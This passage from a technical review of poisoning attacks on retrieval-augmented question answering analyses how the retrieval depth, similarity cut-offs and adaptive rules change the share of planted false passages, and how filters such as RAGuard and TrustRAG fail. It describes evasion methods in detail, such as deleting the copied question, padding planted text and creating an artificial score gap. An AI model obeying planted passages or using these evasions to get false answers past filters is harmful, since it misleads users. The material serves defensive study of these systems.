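The two database rows separately test the effect of the planted share. The second database was a copy of the first, so it added no new evidence. Adding a clean copy lowered attack success by 4.4 points and raised the rate of correct answers by 6.0. Planting the false passages in the copy as well then raised attack success by 6.2 points and lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.6. The net change from using one database was small, with attack success 1.8 points higher and the rate of correct answers 0.6 points lower. This would be expected if the proportion of planted to honest text matters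 more than the total amount. A second database with independent sources might help more than a copy, but the study did not test that.

The experiments used at most 5 passages, so the results mostly cover the range in which a low-ranked planted passage first enters the prompt. They don't measure how much 20 or 50 passages would dilute its effect.

### One planted passage at large k

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one planted passage per question, with k, the number of retrieved passages, ranging from 5 to 100. The planted passage presents the false answer as an update. It acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several institutions. At k = 5, the attack succeeded on 86 to 91 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 per cent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 per cent from MS MARCO, depending on which of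 four small models wrote the answer. A judging model assessed whether each attack succeeded and checked that the system did not give the false answer without the attack.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100 for ToxicRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain, an attack that invents a chain of evidence. They report that success changed differently for each attack as k grew. Success therefore can't depend only on the planted share, because all three attacks planted one passage per question. They add that the largest prompts may have exceeded the models' limits. If so, part of the text, possibly including the planted passage, never reached the model.

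The collections were also far smaller than a real corpus. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, one for each target question. Retrieving 100 passages therefore returned nearly half of the collection, including many planted passages written for other questions. Even at k = 5, 47 per cent of the passages retrieved for Natural Questions were planted, although only one of the five could have been written for the question being asked. The experiment therefore shows how the attacks perform among mostly unrelated text, but it is a weak test of how they perform when a larger k brings in more evidence for the correct answer.

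Small differences between values of k would be hard to detect in any case, because Lu and colleagues ran each setting once and did not always use the same questions. For ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, with the same model, retriever and k, they report 88 per cent success in the main comparison and 71 per cent in a comparison of retrievers. A ten-point difference between two values of k could easily be due to chance.

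Their index also suggests why PoisonedRAG kept 41 per cent of its success at k = 50. They indexed the honest passages that each dataset labels as relevant to the target questions, and for HotpotQA this gave 200 passages for 100 questions, or two per question. If the other honest passages in a prompt of fifty don't contain the answer, the five planted passages compete with two relevant ones, not with forty-five. Let h(k) be the number of honest passages in the top k that support the correct answer. The planted share of the relevant text is then

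n / (n + h(k))

With n = 5 planted passages and h = 2 passages labelled as containing the correct answer, the planted passages make up 71 per cent of those that support an answer, but 10 per cent of all retrieved passages. The 71 per cent is probably too high, because the labels may miss some passages that contain the correct answer. But h(k) stops growing once the retriever has found the available evidence, and after that a larger k adds mostly distractors. Distractors may draw the model's attention away from the planted passages, but they don't contradict them.

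### Where honest passages lose their advantage

If honest passages outnumber planted ones, a defence might identify the planted ones by their disagreement with the rest. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built the defence in *TriShieldRAG* partly on this idea. It first screens individual documents, then ranks the retrieved passages by a trust score, and finally has three language models vote on the answer. They expected the second and third stages to work as long as planted passages made up less than half of the retrieved set.

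One part of the trust score measures how much a passage's wording agrees with the other retrieved passages:

consistency = (words in the passage that also occur in the others) / (all words in the passage)

A repeated word counts as many times as it can be matched. A 50-word passage with 30 words matched elsewhere scores 0.6. Mohanty and colleagues gradually increased the share of planted passages on 100 questions from each of three datasets and looked for the point where planted passages began to score higher than genuine ones.

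| Dataset | Planted share at the crossing | Average consistency of honest passages without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.214 | 0.563 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 | 0.521 |
| MS MARCO | 0.558 | 0.659 |

On two of the three datasets, the honest passages lost their advantage at about half the expected share. The exact values are interpolated because, with five passages, the share can only change in steps of 0.2. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, honest passages scored higher against one planted passage but lower against two. On MS MARCO, they scored higher against two but lower against three.

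This is probably because planted passages for one question all repeat the same claim, so adding a second gives the first a close match in the prompt. Genuine passages written independently vary more in wording, so they can look less consistent even when they are in the majority. MS MARCO passages are short web extracts that share much standard wording, which may be why the attack needed more planted passages to succeed there.

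Mohanty and colleagues tried to turn this explanation into a formula. Writing σ_c for the average overlap among honest passages and σ_p for that among planted ones, they proposed that the crossing lies at

σ_c / (σ_p + σ_c)

They recorded a prediction before measuring each new dataset. The HotpotQA prediction held, but for MS MARCO they predicted a crossing below 0.214 and found 0.558. Putting the measured overlaps into the formula gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508 for the three datasets. None of these matched the results, so they rejected the formula. For now, an operator would have to measure the crossing on their own corpus.

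The attack succeeds more often with each added planted passage, and the whole system doesn't suddenly fail at the crossing. Consistency makes up only 35 per cent of the trust score, and the rest depends on the source and the similarity to the question. Mohanty and colleagues measured the final answers separately on Natural Questions, using planted passages that they had altered to pass the first stage. They filled the five places themselves, so they knew the exact share of planted passages. The system gave the attacker's answer to 2 per cent of questions with no planted passages, 13 per cent with one, 42 per cent with two, 60 per cent with three, 81 per cent with four and 99 per cent with five. The largest increase is from one planted passage to two, where the crossing lies.

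These rates are lower than those for undefended PoisonedRAG at the same shares, but the two experiments used different generators and differently formatted passages. The defence also had an advantage that a real system would lack, because Mohanty and colleagues had labelled the planted passages as coming from an untrusted source, which lowered their trust scores in every test. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the lower scores by using an ordinary source label.

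They also argue that approximate search can raise the planted share, because it sometimes misses honest passages but still finds planted text written to be close to the question. By their formula, a search that finds only 72 per cent of the true top five raises the share of a single planted passage from 20 per cent to about 26 per cent. This assumes that missed passages leave empty places. If the system always fills all k places, a weaker honest passage would usually replace a missed one, so the share would stay at 20 per cent but the evidence against the planted passage would be poorer.

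### Which k suits which attacker

The best k for an attacker depends on how many passages they can plant and where these rank.

| Planted passages | k that helps the attacker most | k that hinders the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Several, above all honest passages | Any k up to the number planted | Many times the number planted |
| One, ranked first | 1 | Large, if the added passages support the correct answer |
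| One, below a few honest passages | Just large enough to include it | Smaller than its rank |
| Many, scattered through the ranking | Wherever they cluster | Smaller than the rank of the first |

An operator normally sets one k, the number of passages retrieved, for all questions. The rank of a planted passage varies from question to question, and the operator doesn't know it in advance. With k = 3, the model never sees a planted passage at rank 4, but one at rank 1 is among only three passages in the prompt. With k = 20, the passage at rank 1 is one of 20, but the model also sees anything planted at ranks 4 to 20.

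The attacker can respond to a larger k by planting more passages. To fill a share s of the prompt, they need about s · k high-ranking passages, so a fifth of the prompt takes one passage at k = 5 and ten at k = 50. Zou and colleagues found that success at k = 50 rose again as they planted more. The attacker writes the extra passages only once, but the operator pays for the longer prompt on every query. A large k can also add distractors that make weaker models less accurate, and it can disrupt a filter. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), going from 5 to 10 passages raised a detector's false-positive rate from 13 to 58 per cent.

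A very small k, by contrast, can exclude the legitimate passages that would have contradicted a planted one, and it lowers the chance of finding the answer to ordinary questions. Between these extremes, the useful range depends on how much good evidence the corpus contains for each question. Raising k weakens the attack when many independent documents support the correct answer, because more of them enter the prompt, but if only two do, even a prompt of fifty passages contains at most those two.

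## What a similarity cut-off removes

A similarity cut-off can leave no passages, so the system can decline to answer without relying on the model to detect useless passages. Models often fail to detect them, and the commercial models that Shim and colleagues tested became worse at declining when they received more text.

A similarity cut-off only works if relevant passages score above it and irrelevant ones below it. In *Rank and scores*, an online query about an embedding model, a user with a collection of mathematical definitions reports high scores even for unrelated questions, and setting a threshold did not help.

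### The same number on different scales

Different encoders give similarity scores in different ranges. The encoder E5 gives cosine scores between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to its Hugging Face model card, *e5 large*. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, the user GiliGold reported scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read" and 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", so a cut-off of 0.75 would have let both pairs through.

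The narrow range comes from training. The encoder sees a question with one right passage and several wrong ones, and the training objective converts each cosine score s into a weight:

weight of passage i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Training pushes the weight of the right passage towards 1. The temperature, τ, is 0.01 for E5, so a passage that scores 0.05 higher than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times the other's weight. Once unrelated texts trail the right passage by that much, further training does little to lower their scores.

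The same similarity score can indicate a strong match with one encoder and unrelated text with another. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a score of 0.71 is enough to indicate a strong match with the encoder BGE-small, while E5-small needs about 0.92 for the same quality. A developer using OpenAI's older encoder ada-002 got 0.70 for a sentence about a recession and another about tulips (*Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*).

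Different encoders produce more similar rankings than scores. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark for matching idioms across languages, compares two encoders on 18,785 pairs. The encoders' rankings had a correlation of 0.78, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs. An operator who changes the encoder has to set the cut-off again, and a conversion formula won't fully replace that work, because the order changes too. A team testing a move from ada-002 to a newer OpenAI encoder describes changes in both the scores and their order in *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*.

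In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) fitted a function for each of six models that converts its cosine scores into human similarity ratings without reversing the order of any two sentence pairs. After this calibration, one threshold selected pairs of similar quality with every model, but the values shifted on two datasets that people had rated differently. The ratings measure how similar two sentences are, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it.

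Even with the same encoder, a cut-off that works on a small corpus may not work on a larger one. Suppose that one irrelevant passage in 10,000 scores above 0.75 for a typical question. A cut-off of 0.75 would then let through about one irrelevant passage for every ten questions in a corpus of 1,000 passages, but about a hundred for each question in a corpus of a million.

### What the cosine measures

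More basically, the cosine between two learned vectors may have no fixed meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) examined simple recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. One common training objective depends only on these predictions. Stretching one axis of all the item vectors and shrinking the same axis of the user vectors by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

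Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user has the vector (3, 2). The user's dot products with the items are 5 and 1. If each item's first entry is tripled and the user's first entry is divided by three, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (1, 2). The dot products are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Both sets of vectors are equally good solutions, so there is no basis in the data for preferring either cosine.

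Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models. They expect similar problems in deep networks, which include text encoders, but don't demonstrate them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for many text encoders. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases. For example, with two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), one can stretch one axis and shrink the other so that both lengths stay at 1 but the cosine changes. Such cases don't arise in a large collection of varied items.

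The objection is therefore weaker for text retrieval than for recommender systems. Contrastive training of the kind used for E5 normalises the vectors to a fixed length, but this does not fix the scale of the similarity scores. E5 still gives unrelated words a score of 0.8.

### Cutting at the largest gap

Instead of using a fixed cut-off, several methods look for a drop in the scores for each question. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) propose the simplest, Adaptive-k, in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*. It sorts the passages by score and cuts at the largest gap between consecutive scores. It then adds the next five passages, in case relevant ones lie just below the cut. It ignores gaps in the lowest tenth of the ranking, because cutting there would keep nearly all the text.

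The table compares Adaptive-k with fixed amounts of text on three sets of 100 factual questions. Scores are the average percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, and token counts are for GPT-4o.

| Text in the prompt | Tokens | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Best 1,000 tokens | 831 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 76.7 |
| Best 5,000 tokens | 3,911 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 80.3 |
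| Whole text | 110,336 | 50.3 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Adaptive-k | 934 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 76.3 |

Adaptive-k uses 99 per cent fewer tokens than the whole text, but it saves none compared with a fixed 1,000 tokens and is about as accurate. On the HotpotQA dataset, it kept roughly eight passages per question. Five of those were the buffer, so the rule was close to a fixed k. A fixed 5,000 tokens gave better answers with all three models, at about four times the cost.

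Adaptive-k adapts more on questions that need many facts. Taguchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o texts of about 100,000 tokens, of which between 5,000 and 50,000 were relevant. Adaptive-k kept 66 to 76 per cent of the relevant text across this range, whereas the share captured by retrieving a fixed 5,000 tokens fell from 52 to 8 per cent as the amount of relevant text grew. Averaged over all conditions, retrieving a fixed 25,000 tokens still scored slightly higher than Adaptive-k (38.6 against 37.3) and used fewer tokens. However, the best fixed amount varied from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, and an operator may not know it in advance.

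Adaptive-k needs no threshold, but it still depends on the encoder. When the researchers replaced the BGE encoder with GTE, the share of relevant HotpotQA passages that Adaptive-k retrieved fell from 70.8 to 5.5 per cent. Part of that loss came from poorer ranking, since the share also fell, from 90.8 to 25.8 per cent, for a method that retrieves a fixed 5,000 tokens.

### Looking for clusters

The largest single gap may be an accident. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval*, group the scores first and consider only the gaps between groups. Their program fetches N candidates, converts the similarities to distances from 0 to 1 and runs a standard clustering algorithm. For each rank i at which a new cluster begins, it calculates

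score = (gap before i) / (largest gap between clusters) + i/N

The program cuts before the rank with the highest score. The second term favours later cuts, so that an early gap doesn't make the program discard too many passages.

Xu and colleagues replayed 1,400 real questions about the software documentation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The table shows an automatic judge's ratings of the answers. Its last column gives the share of answers that contained fabricated information when checked against the retrieved passages.

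| Rule | Passages | Tokens | Seconds | Answer relevancy | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 16 | 16.0 | 14,896 | 5.14 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| k = 40 | 40.0 | 34,472 | 6.99 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Clusters | 15.6 | 13,477 | 5.46 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The similarity cut-off used 61 per cent fewer tokens than k = 40, with nearly the same relevancy. The comparison with k = 16 is more informative because both rules supply about the same number of passages. The cut-off's fabrication rate was six percentage points lower than that of k = 16, which is unlikely to be due to chance over 1,400 questions, though its two-point advantage over k = 40 could be.

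The clustering rule discards too much on harder questions. Xu and colleagues ran a separate test with one correct document per question, including paraphrased questions for which that document was hard to find. The top ten results contained the correct document for 87 per cent of these paraphrased questions. The clustering rule kept 3.5 documents on average, and these included the correct one for only 69 per cent of the questions.

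### Testing the tail

Song, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, start from the irrelevant end of the list. They assume that the scores of irrelevant passages come from a single distribution, and that a standard family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions, can describe its lowest part. If a proposed cut-off leaves relevant passages below it, the scores there are a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones, and a single curve fits them badly.

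The method plots score against rank, with both scaled from 0 to 1, and finds the bend in the curve. It then tests the cuts within √(N log N) ranks of the bend, where N is the number of candidates. For each cut, it fits a Pareto curve to all the lower scores and measures the squared distance between the fitted and actual distributions. It chooses the cut with the smallest distance. The method requires at least five scores below the cut.

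Song and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on three question sets. Their method scored about 66 per cent on each, while Adaptive-k scored 44 to 52. Average answer accuracy was 61.6 per cent with their method and 57.8 with Adaptive-k. Adaptive-k's performance also varied widely between questions. On WebQuestions, its average precision of 54.7 and recall of 76.3 would give an F1 of about 64 if both were the same for every question, but its average F1 was 51.7, so it must have kept far too few passages for some questions and far too many for others.

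The practical gain is uncertain because the comparison does not include retrieval with a fixed number of passages, k. Even the best possible cut on WebQuestions, chosen with knowledge of the right answers, kept 96 per cent of the relevant passages at a precision of 54 per cent. The best cuts therefore lay deep in the ranking, and a large fixed k might have done nearly as well.

A small outside test found little difference between adaptive and fixed rules. In *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Chouhan and Gertz (2025) selected sentences from clinical notes for 20 patient cases. A fixed k of 10 and a rule that cuts at the bend in the scores both reached an F1 of 0.50, while an earlier tail method reached 0.42 and cutting at the first sharp drop reached 0.27. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers from the selected sentences, the overall scores were 0.35 or 0.36 for the bend rule, the tail method and fixed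 values of 10, 15 and 20.

### Choosing the depth from the question

The number of passages can also be set before the search. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, Yamangil and Wang, 2026) concerns an assistant for personal injury lawyers, who tend to ask the same kinds of question. Finding a plaintiff's date of birth takes one document, but listing all treatments may require the whole medical file.

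Xia and colleagues grouped 6,820 past questions into 80 clusters. A language model labelled the relevant pages for 21 questions from each cluster. For each of these questions, they found the depth beyond which more pages added almost nothing to a standard measure of ranking quality. Each cluster's k is the mean of these depths plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, for example, k would be 50. Phrases such as "list all" override the cluster's value and set k to its maximum of 100.

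Compared with a fixed k of 50, the method cut tokens by 36 per cent on questions where it chose a smaller k and raised them by 86 per cent on the others. F1 improved by 37 per cent in both groups, if the published figures are relative gains, as their size implies. In a live test over all questions, tokens rose by 51 per cent and F1 by 36.6 per cent. The method thus improved the answers by using more tokens overall, and it saved tokens only on simple questions.

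### A planted passage above the cut-off

None of these tests involved an attacker. No published experiment seems to vary a minimum retrieval score while the corpus contains planted passages. The closest is *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which varies a detector's threshold for how closely a passage's words match the question and answer. The argument that follows is theoretical and uses invented scores.

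Suppose the top five passages for a question are a planted one at 0.88 and honest ones at 0.82, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.55.

| Minimum score | Honest passages kept | Planted passages kept | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 5) | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | – |

A cut-off of 0.75 raises the planted passage's share of the results from a fifth to a third, and a cut-off of 0.85 leaves the model with only the attacker's text. Whenever the planted passage ranks first, as it does here, no cut-off can remove it and keep an honest passage, because a cut-off removes the lowest-scoring passages first.

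If the passage at 0.55 was a distractor, the cut-off removes nothing useful. Removing the last accurate passage does more harm to the answer, because in the health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, even one accurate document beside a misleading one restored part of GPT-4.1's accuracy.

### The adaptive rules on the same list

The gaps between the five scores are 0.06, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.16. Cutting at the largest gap keeps four passages, so the planted share is a quarter. If the program leaves out the lowest tenth and rounds down, it ignores the last passage and cuts below 0.79, which keeps three passages and makes the planted share a third. In either case, Adaptive-k's buffer restores the honest passages that were cut, and in a larger corpus it also adds whichever passages rank next.

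An attacker can create a gap on purpose, as Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge. If the planted passage scored 0.99 instead of 0.88, its lead of 0.17 over the next passage would be the largest gap, and it would be the only passage above the cut-off. The buffer would then add the next five passages, so one in six would be planted. Without a buffer, the planted share would be 100 per cent. Text that carries a false answer will rarely score 0.99, but a much smaller lead is enough when the other passages' scores are close together.

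On this list, the clustering rule keeps three or four passages, depending on the algorithm. K-means, a common method, keeps the top three when it groups passages by both rank and distance. An algorithm that isolates the last passage keeps four. The term i/N makes a false early gap less useful to the attacker. With 40 candidates, a boundary after the first passage scores at most 1.05, and a boundary halfway down the list scores higher with a gap just over half as large.

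The tail test can't run on five passages, because it needs five scores below the cut. On a longer list it applies to the low scores, so it can't reject a passage for being suspiciously close to the question. One advantage of choosing k from the question alone is that nothing the attacker plants can change it. If k is 5, the share stays at a fifth.

All these rules keep the highest-ranked passages and differ only in where they stop. Removing the planted passage itself would require an upper limit on the score, which some detectors use. Shim and colleagues' learned method can also skip the highest-scoring passages, but they trained it to improve accuracy in a setting without an attacker.

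### When planted text scores high

The example assumes that the planted passage outranks every honest one. In the CorruptRAG experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that most kinds of planted passage ranked in the top five, though not necessarily first, for 97 to 99 per cent of MS MARCO questions. A cut-off high enough to remove a passage in the top five would leave at most the four passages ranked above it.

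However, attackers cannot always reach a high cosine score. The BadRAG and Phantom attacks did poorly in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which used cosine similarity. When the researchers switched to the dot product, BadRAG succeeded on 72 to 81 per cent of questions and Phantom on 97 per cent. Much of both attacks' dot-product score probably came from the length of their vectors, which cosine similarity ignores.

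A minimum score does help against planted text that ranks below the honest passages. If the planted passage in the example scored 0.71 and an honest one 0.88, the cut-off of 0.75 would remove the planted passage and keep three honest ones. Planted text could score this low when a false article shares the question's subject but not its wording, or when someone alters a low-ranked page in a cache.

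The cut-off protects least against planted text on questions the corpus cannot answer, which is where it is otherwise most useful. Without an attack, no passage reaches the cut-off and the system declines to answer. If an attacker plants one that does, it becomes the only retrieved text in the prompt. An operator could require at least two passages above the cut-off before the system answers. However, an attacker who can plant one passage can usually plant another, and the system would also refuse questions that have only one good source.

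## Filters that try to detect planted passages

A minimum similarity score can't remove a planted passage that ranks above the legitimate ones without removing those too. Filters look for signs that someone wrote a passage to manipulate the system, and most run between retrieval and generation. They rely on four signals, each of which can also appear in legitimate text.

| Signal | Why planted text may show it | Honest text that may show it too |
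|---|---|---|
| Very high similarity to the question | The attacker imitated the question to get the passage retrieved | A help page that lists users' questions |
| Passages very similar to one another | One attacker wrote them all for one answer | Copies of the same agency report |
| Improbable wording | A program swapped words to raise the retriever's score | Tables, part numbers, bad scans |
| Many words from the question and the answer | The passage states the false answer and little else | A short, direct, correct answer |

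All four concern the way a passage is written. A well-written false passage that resembles its honest neighbours gives none of them.

### RAGuard

RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, combines two of these signals. It retrieves three times as many passages as the generator will read, normally fifteen instead of five, partly to bring in more honest text. To measure improbable wording, it uses a small language model, GPT-2, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. For a text R of n words, the score is

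f(R) = −(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

Cheng and colleagues call this perplexity, though strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. A high value means that the wording surprised the model. RAGuard splits each passage into two halves and applies three tests:

- the difference f(first half) − f(second half), which is suspicious if it is among the highest or lowest 2.5 per cent of values in a reference sample
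- the larger of the two values, which is suspicious in the highest 2.5 per cent
- the similarity to the question, also suspicious in the highest 2.5 per cent

The filter removes any passage that fails even one test. The tests cover four tails of 2.5 per cent each, so up to 10 per cent of genuine passages should fail.

RAGuard missed 3.8 per cent of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, 5.9 per cent on HotpotQA and 7.6 per cent on MS MARCO. When there was no attack, it removed between 2.5 and 6.3 per cent of legitimate passages. However, the published description of the procedure must be incomplete. It says that the thresholds come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the corpus. In a corpus of 2.68 million passages, about 67,000 are in the top 2.5 per cent for similarity to any given question, so practically every retrieved passage would fail the third test. The low false-positive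 rates suggest that this threshold was set in some other way in the experiments.

The formal guarantee that Cheng and colleagues add doesn't help an operator either. They calculate it from the share of planted passages in the whole corpus, as if the retriever picked passages at random. But attackers write passages to be retrieved, so planted passages can make up a larger share of what the retriever returns.

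RAGuard was also tested against two attacks meant to evade it. In one, GPT-4 wrote new passages, and in the other, people rewrote the planted text. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 4.8 per cent of the GPT-4 passages and 1.7 per cent of the human-rewritten ones. The human-rewritten passages were easier to detect than the originals, which suggests that the rewriting was not a strong attack. The prompt for GPT-4 didn't mention the filter.

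Several unrelated projects share the name RAGuard, so a result reported under that name may not concern the one described here. Besides this filter, there is a fact-checking dataset for testing models on misleading passages, a layered defence by Kolhe and co-authors, and a method by Walker and co-authors for safer use of retrieved text.

### TrustRAG and FilterRAG

TrustRAG, another defence from 2025, first clusters the embeddings of the retrieved passages and treats a group of very similar passages as suspicious (Wei, Hu and colleagues, *ShieldRAG*, 2026). Before removing the group, it checks how much wording the passages share, to avoid removing a genuine passage that happens to fall into the cluster. A later stage compares the remaining text with the model's own knowledge.

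The clustering stage uses fixed thresholds, and its false-positive rate varies widely between corpora. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that it removed 1.4 per cent of legitimate passages on a medical corpus and 66.5 per cent on a financial one, perhaps because financial reports repeat much of their wording. On Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 20.5 per cent without an attack and 55.2 per cent under PoisonedRAG.

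FilterRAG, from *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses overlap with the answer. A small language model reads the question with one retrieved passage and drafts an answer. The filter then calculates

density = (occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or the draft) / (different words in the passage)

FilterRAG removes passages whose density reaches a threshold. Density is the number of times that words from the question or the draft occur in a passage, divided by the number of different words in the passage. If matching words occur 18 times in a passage with 40 different words, its density is 0.45. Repeating a matching word raises the density, because every occurrence counts as a match but the word counts only once among the different words.

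FilterRAG's reported threshold range of 0.6 to 1.0 applies to comparisons between words, not to the cosine similarity between question and passage embeddings, so using one of these values as a retrieval cut-off would be a mistake.

A high density threshold lets planted passages through, while a low one removes good answers. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, is meant to avoid this trade-off by using a classifier trained on density, perplexity and two related measures. The classifier needs labelled examples of planted text, so it may learn patterns specific to the attack in its training data and miss planted passages written differently.

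### Removing the copied question

PoisonedRAG's released program puts the target question, word for word, in front of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the attack's original Natural Questions passages and ran the filters on both versions. All filters judged the same ten candidates per question. The table gives miss rates, with false-positive rates in brackets, both in per cent.

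| Filter | With the copied question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1 (6.5) | 76.3 (6.1) |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0 (14.9) | 7.0 (15.3) |
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100.0 (0.5) | 100.0 (0.5) |
| Search for the question's wording | 0.0 (2.5) | 88.2 (2.3) |

The last row shows a deliberately crude detector that only checks whether a passage contains the question. It beat RAGuard on the original attack, so that attack is an easy test for a filter. When the question was removed from the planted passages, RAGuard missed three quarters of them, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The removal probably affects two of RAGuard's checks, since the passage becomes less similar to the question and its two halves become more alike.

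The attacker loses little by shortening the passages. The retriever still selected 93 per cent of them in a corpus of about 24,000 passages, though Kumar and Sahaym expect a lower share in a corpus of millions, where more genuine passages compete.

TrustRAG remained effective because five passages written for the same false answer still resemble one another. Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages its own retriever ranked highest. With the copied question, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99 per cent of the planted passages, but it left the prompt empty for 84 questions because it deleted every passage. Without the copied question, the top five included 2.4 planted passages on average, and the filter removed 85 per cent of them.

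### Padding

Length gave the planted text away on other corpora. On the medical corpus, planted passages had around 40 words, and nearly all honest ones were longer. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to a normal length in two ways, once with genuine sentences and once with the same sentences' words in random order. The random version adds length and familiar vocabulary but no content. These are the miss rates, in per cent, including those of a classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves:

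| Planted medical text | RAGuard | TrustRAG, clustering stage | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Padded with shuffled words | 0.0 | 82.7 | 98.6 |
| Padded with genuine sentences | 51.9 | 78.1 | 98.5 |

Padding probably defeats the clustering because each passage gets different filler, so the passages no longer resemble one another closely. RAGuard easily detects padding made of shuffled words, because GPT-2 assigns them a low probability, but padding with genuine sentences brings a passage's average probability back to normal. All these passages still contained the copied question, and the retriever selected 96 per cent of those padded with shuffled words and 84 per cent of those padded with genuine sentences.

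Deleting the question hurts RAGuard but has little effect on TrustRAG, while the reverse is true of nonsense padding. Testing only one of these changes could therefore make either filter look robust, depending on the change.

Few published evaluations rule out such shortcuts. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations. In eight, the planted text verifiably contained the target question. Another five used text that stood out by its length or repetition. In one of these, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the honest ones exactly 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two used other constructions without the question, and Kumar and Sahaym could not determine the construction for the remaining six. Twelve of the 21, including those of TrustRAG and FilterRAG, reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter used.

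Their own experiments have limits too. They tested 40 questions per corpus with one small retriever and no reranker, and wrote most of the planted text from templates. RAGuard has no released code, so they rebuilt it. Their version missed 19.1 per cent of the original passages, compared with the 3.8 per cent that Cheng and colleagues reported. This discrepancy is too small to explain the rise to 76.3 per cent, but the original program might give a different figure.

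### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC measures only whether planted passages get higher suspicion scores than honest ones, not how well a particular cut-off separates them. In an invented example with five honest and four planted passages, the filter removes every passage that scores above 0.50.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Honest passages | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 |
| Planted passages, original | 0.93, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 |
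| Planted passages, edited | 0.06, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |

With the original passages, AUROC is 1 and the filter misses no planted passages. After the edit, three of the four planted passages still outscore all five honest ones, and the fourth outscores four of them. AUROC is therefore 0.95, because the planted passage scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs of planted and honest passages. But every planted passage now scores below the 0.50 threshold, so the miss rate is 100 per cent. A threshold of 0.10 would have caught three of the four without removing any honest passages.

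When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical passages with shuffled words, their classifier's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate at the threshold in use rose from 0 to 98.6 per cent. At a threshold that removes 5 per cent of genuine passages, it would have missed 32.1 per cent of the planted ones.

The classifier failed because it had learned to treat short passages as planted and passages of normal length as genuine. When retrained without length as an input, it missed 2.6 per cent of the passages padded with shuffled words. A model built from decision trees missed none of them, even with length included, so the size of the collapse is specific to the first classifier.

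An operator can partly correct such a failure by setting the threshold from the scores of genuine passages, which requires no examples of the attack. When Kumar and Sahaym tested this on planted passages padded with genuine sentences, the miss rate fell from 98.3 to 75.0 per cent, and the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 percentage points.

No threshold helps if the classifier cannot rank planted passages apart from genuine ones. On the medical corpus, deleting the question from planted passages and matching their length to genuine ones left the classifier with an AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance. These changes also made the attack mostly ineffective, because the retriever selected only 18 per cent of the altered passages. Planted passages modelled on genuine ones were more dangerous. On Natural Questions, they reduced AUROC to 0.518 and raised the miss rate to 94.8 per cent, and the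 retriever still selected 86 per cent of them.

### Why a larger k can break a filter

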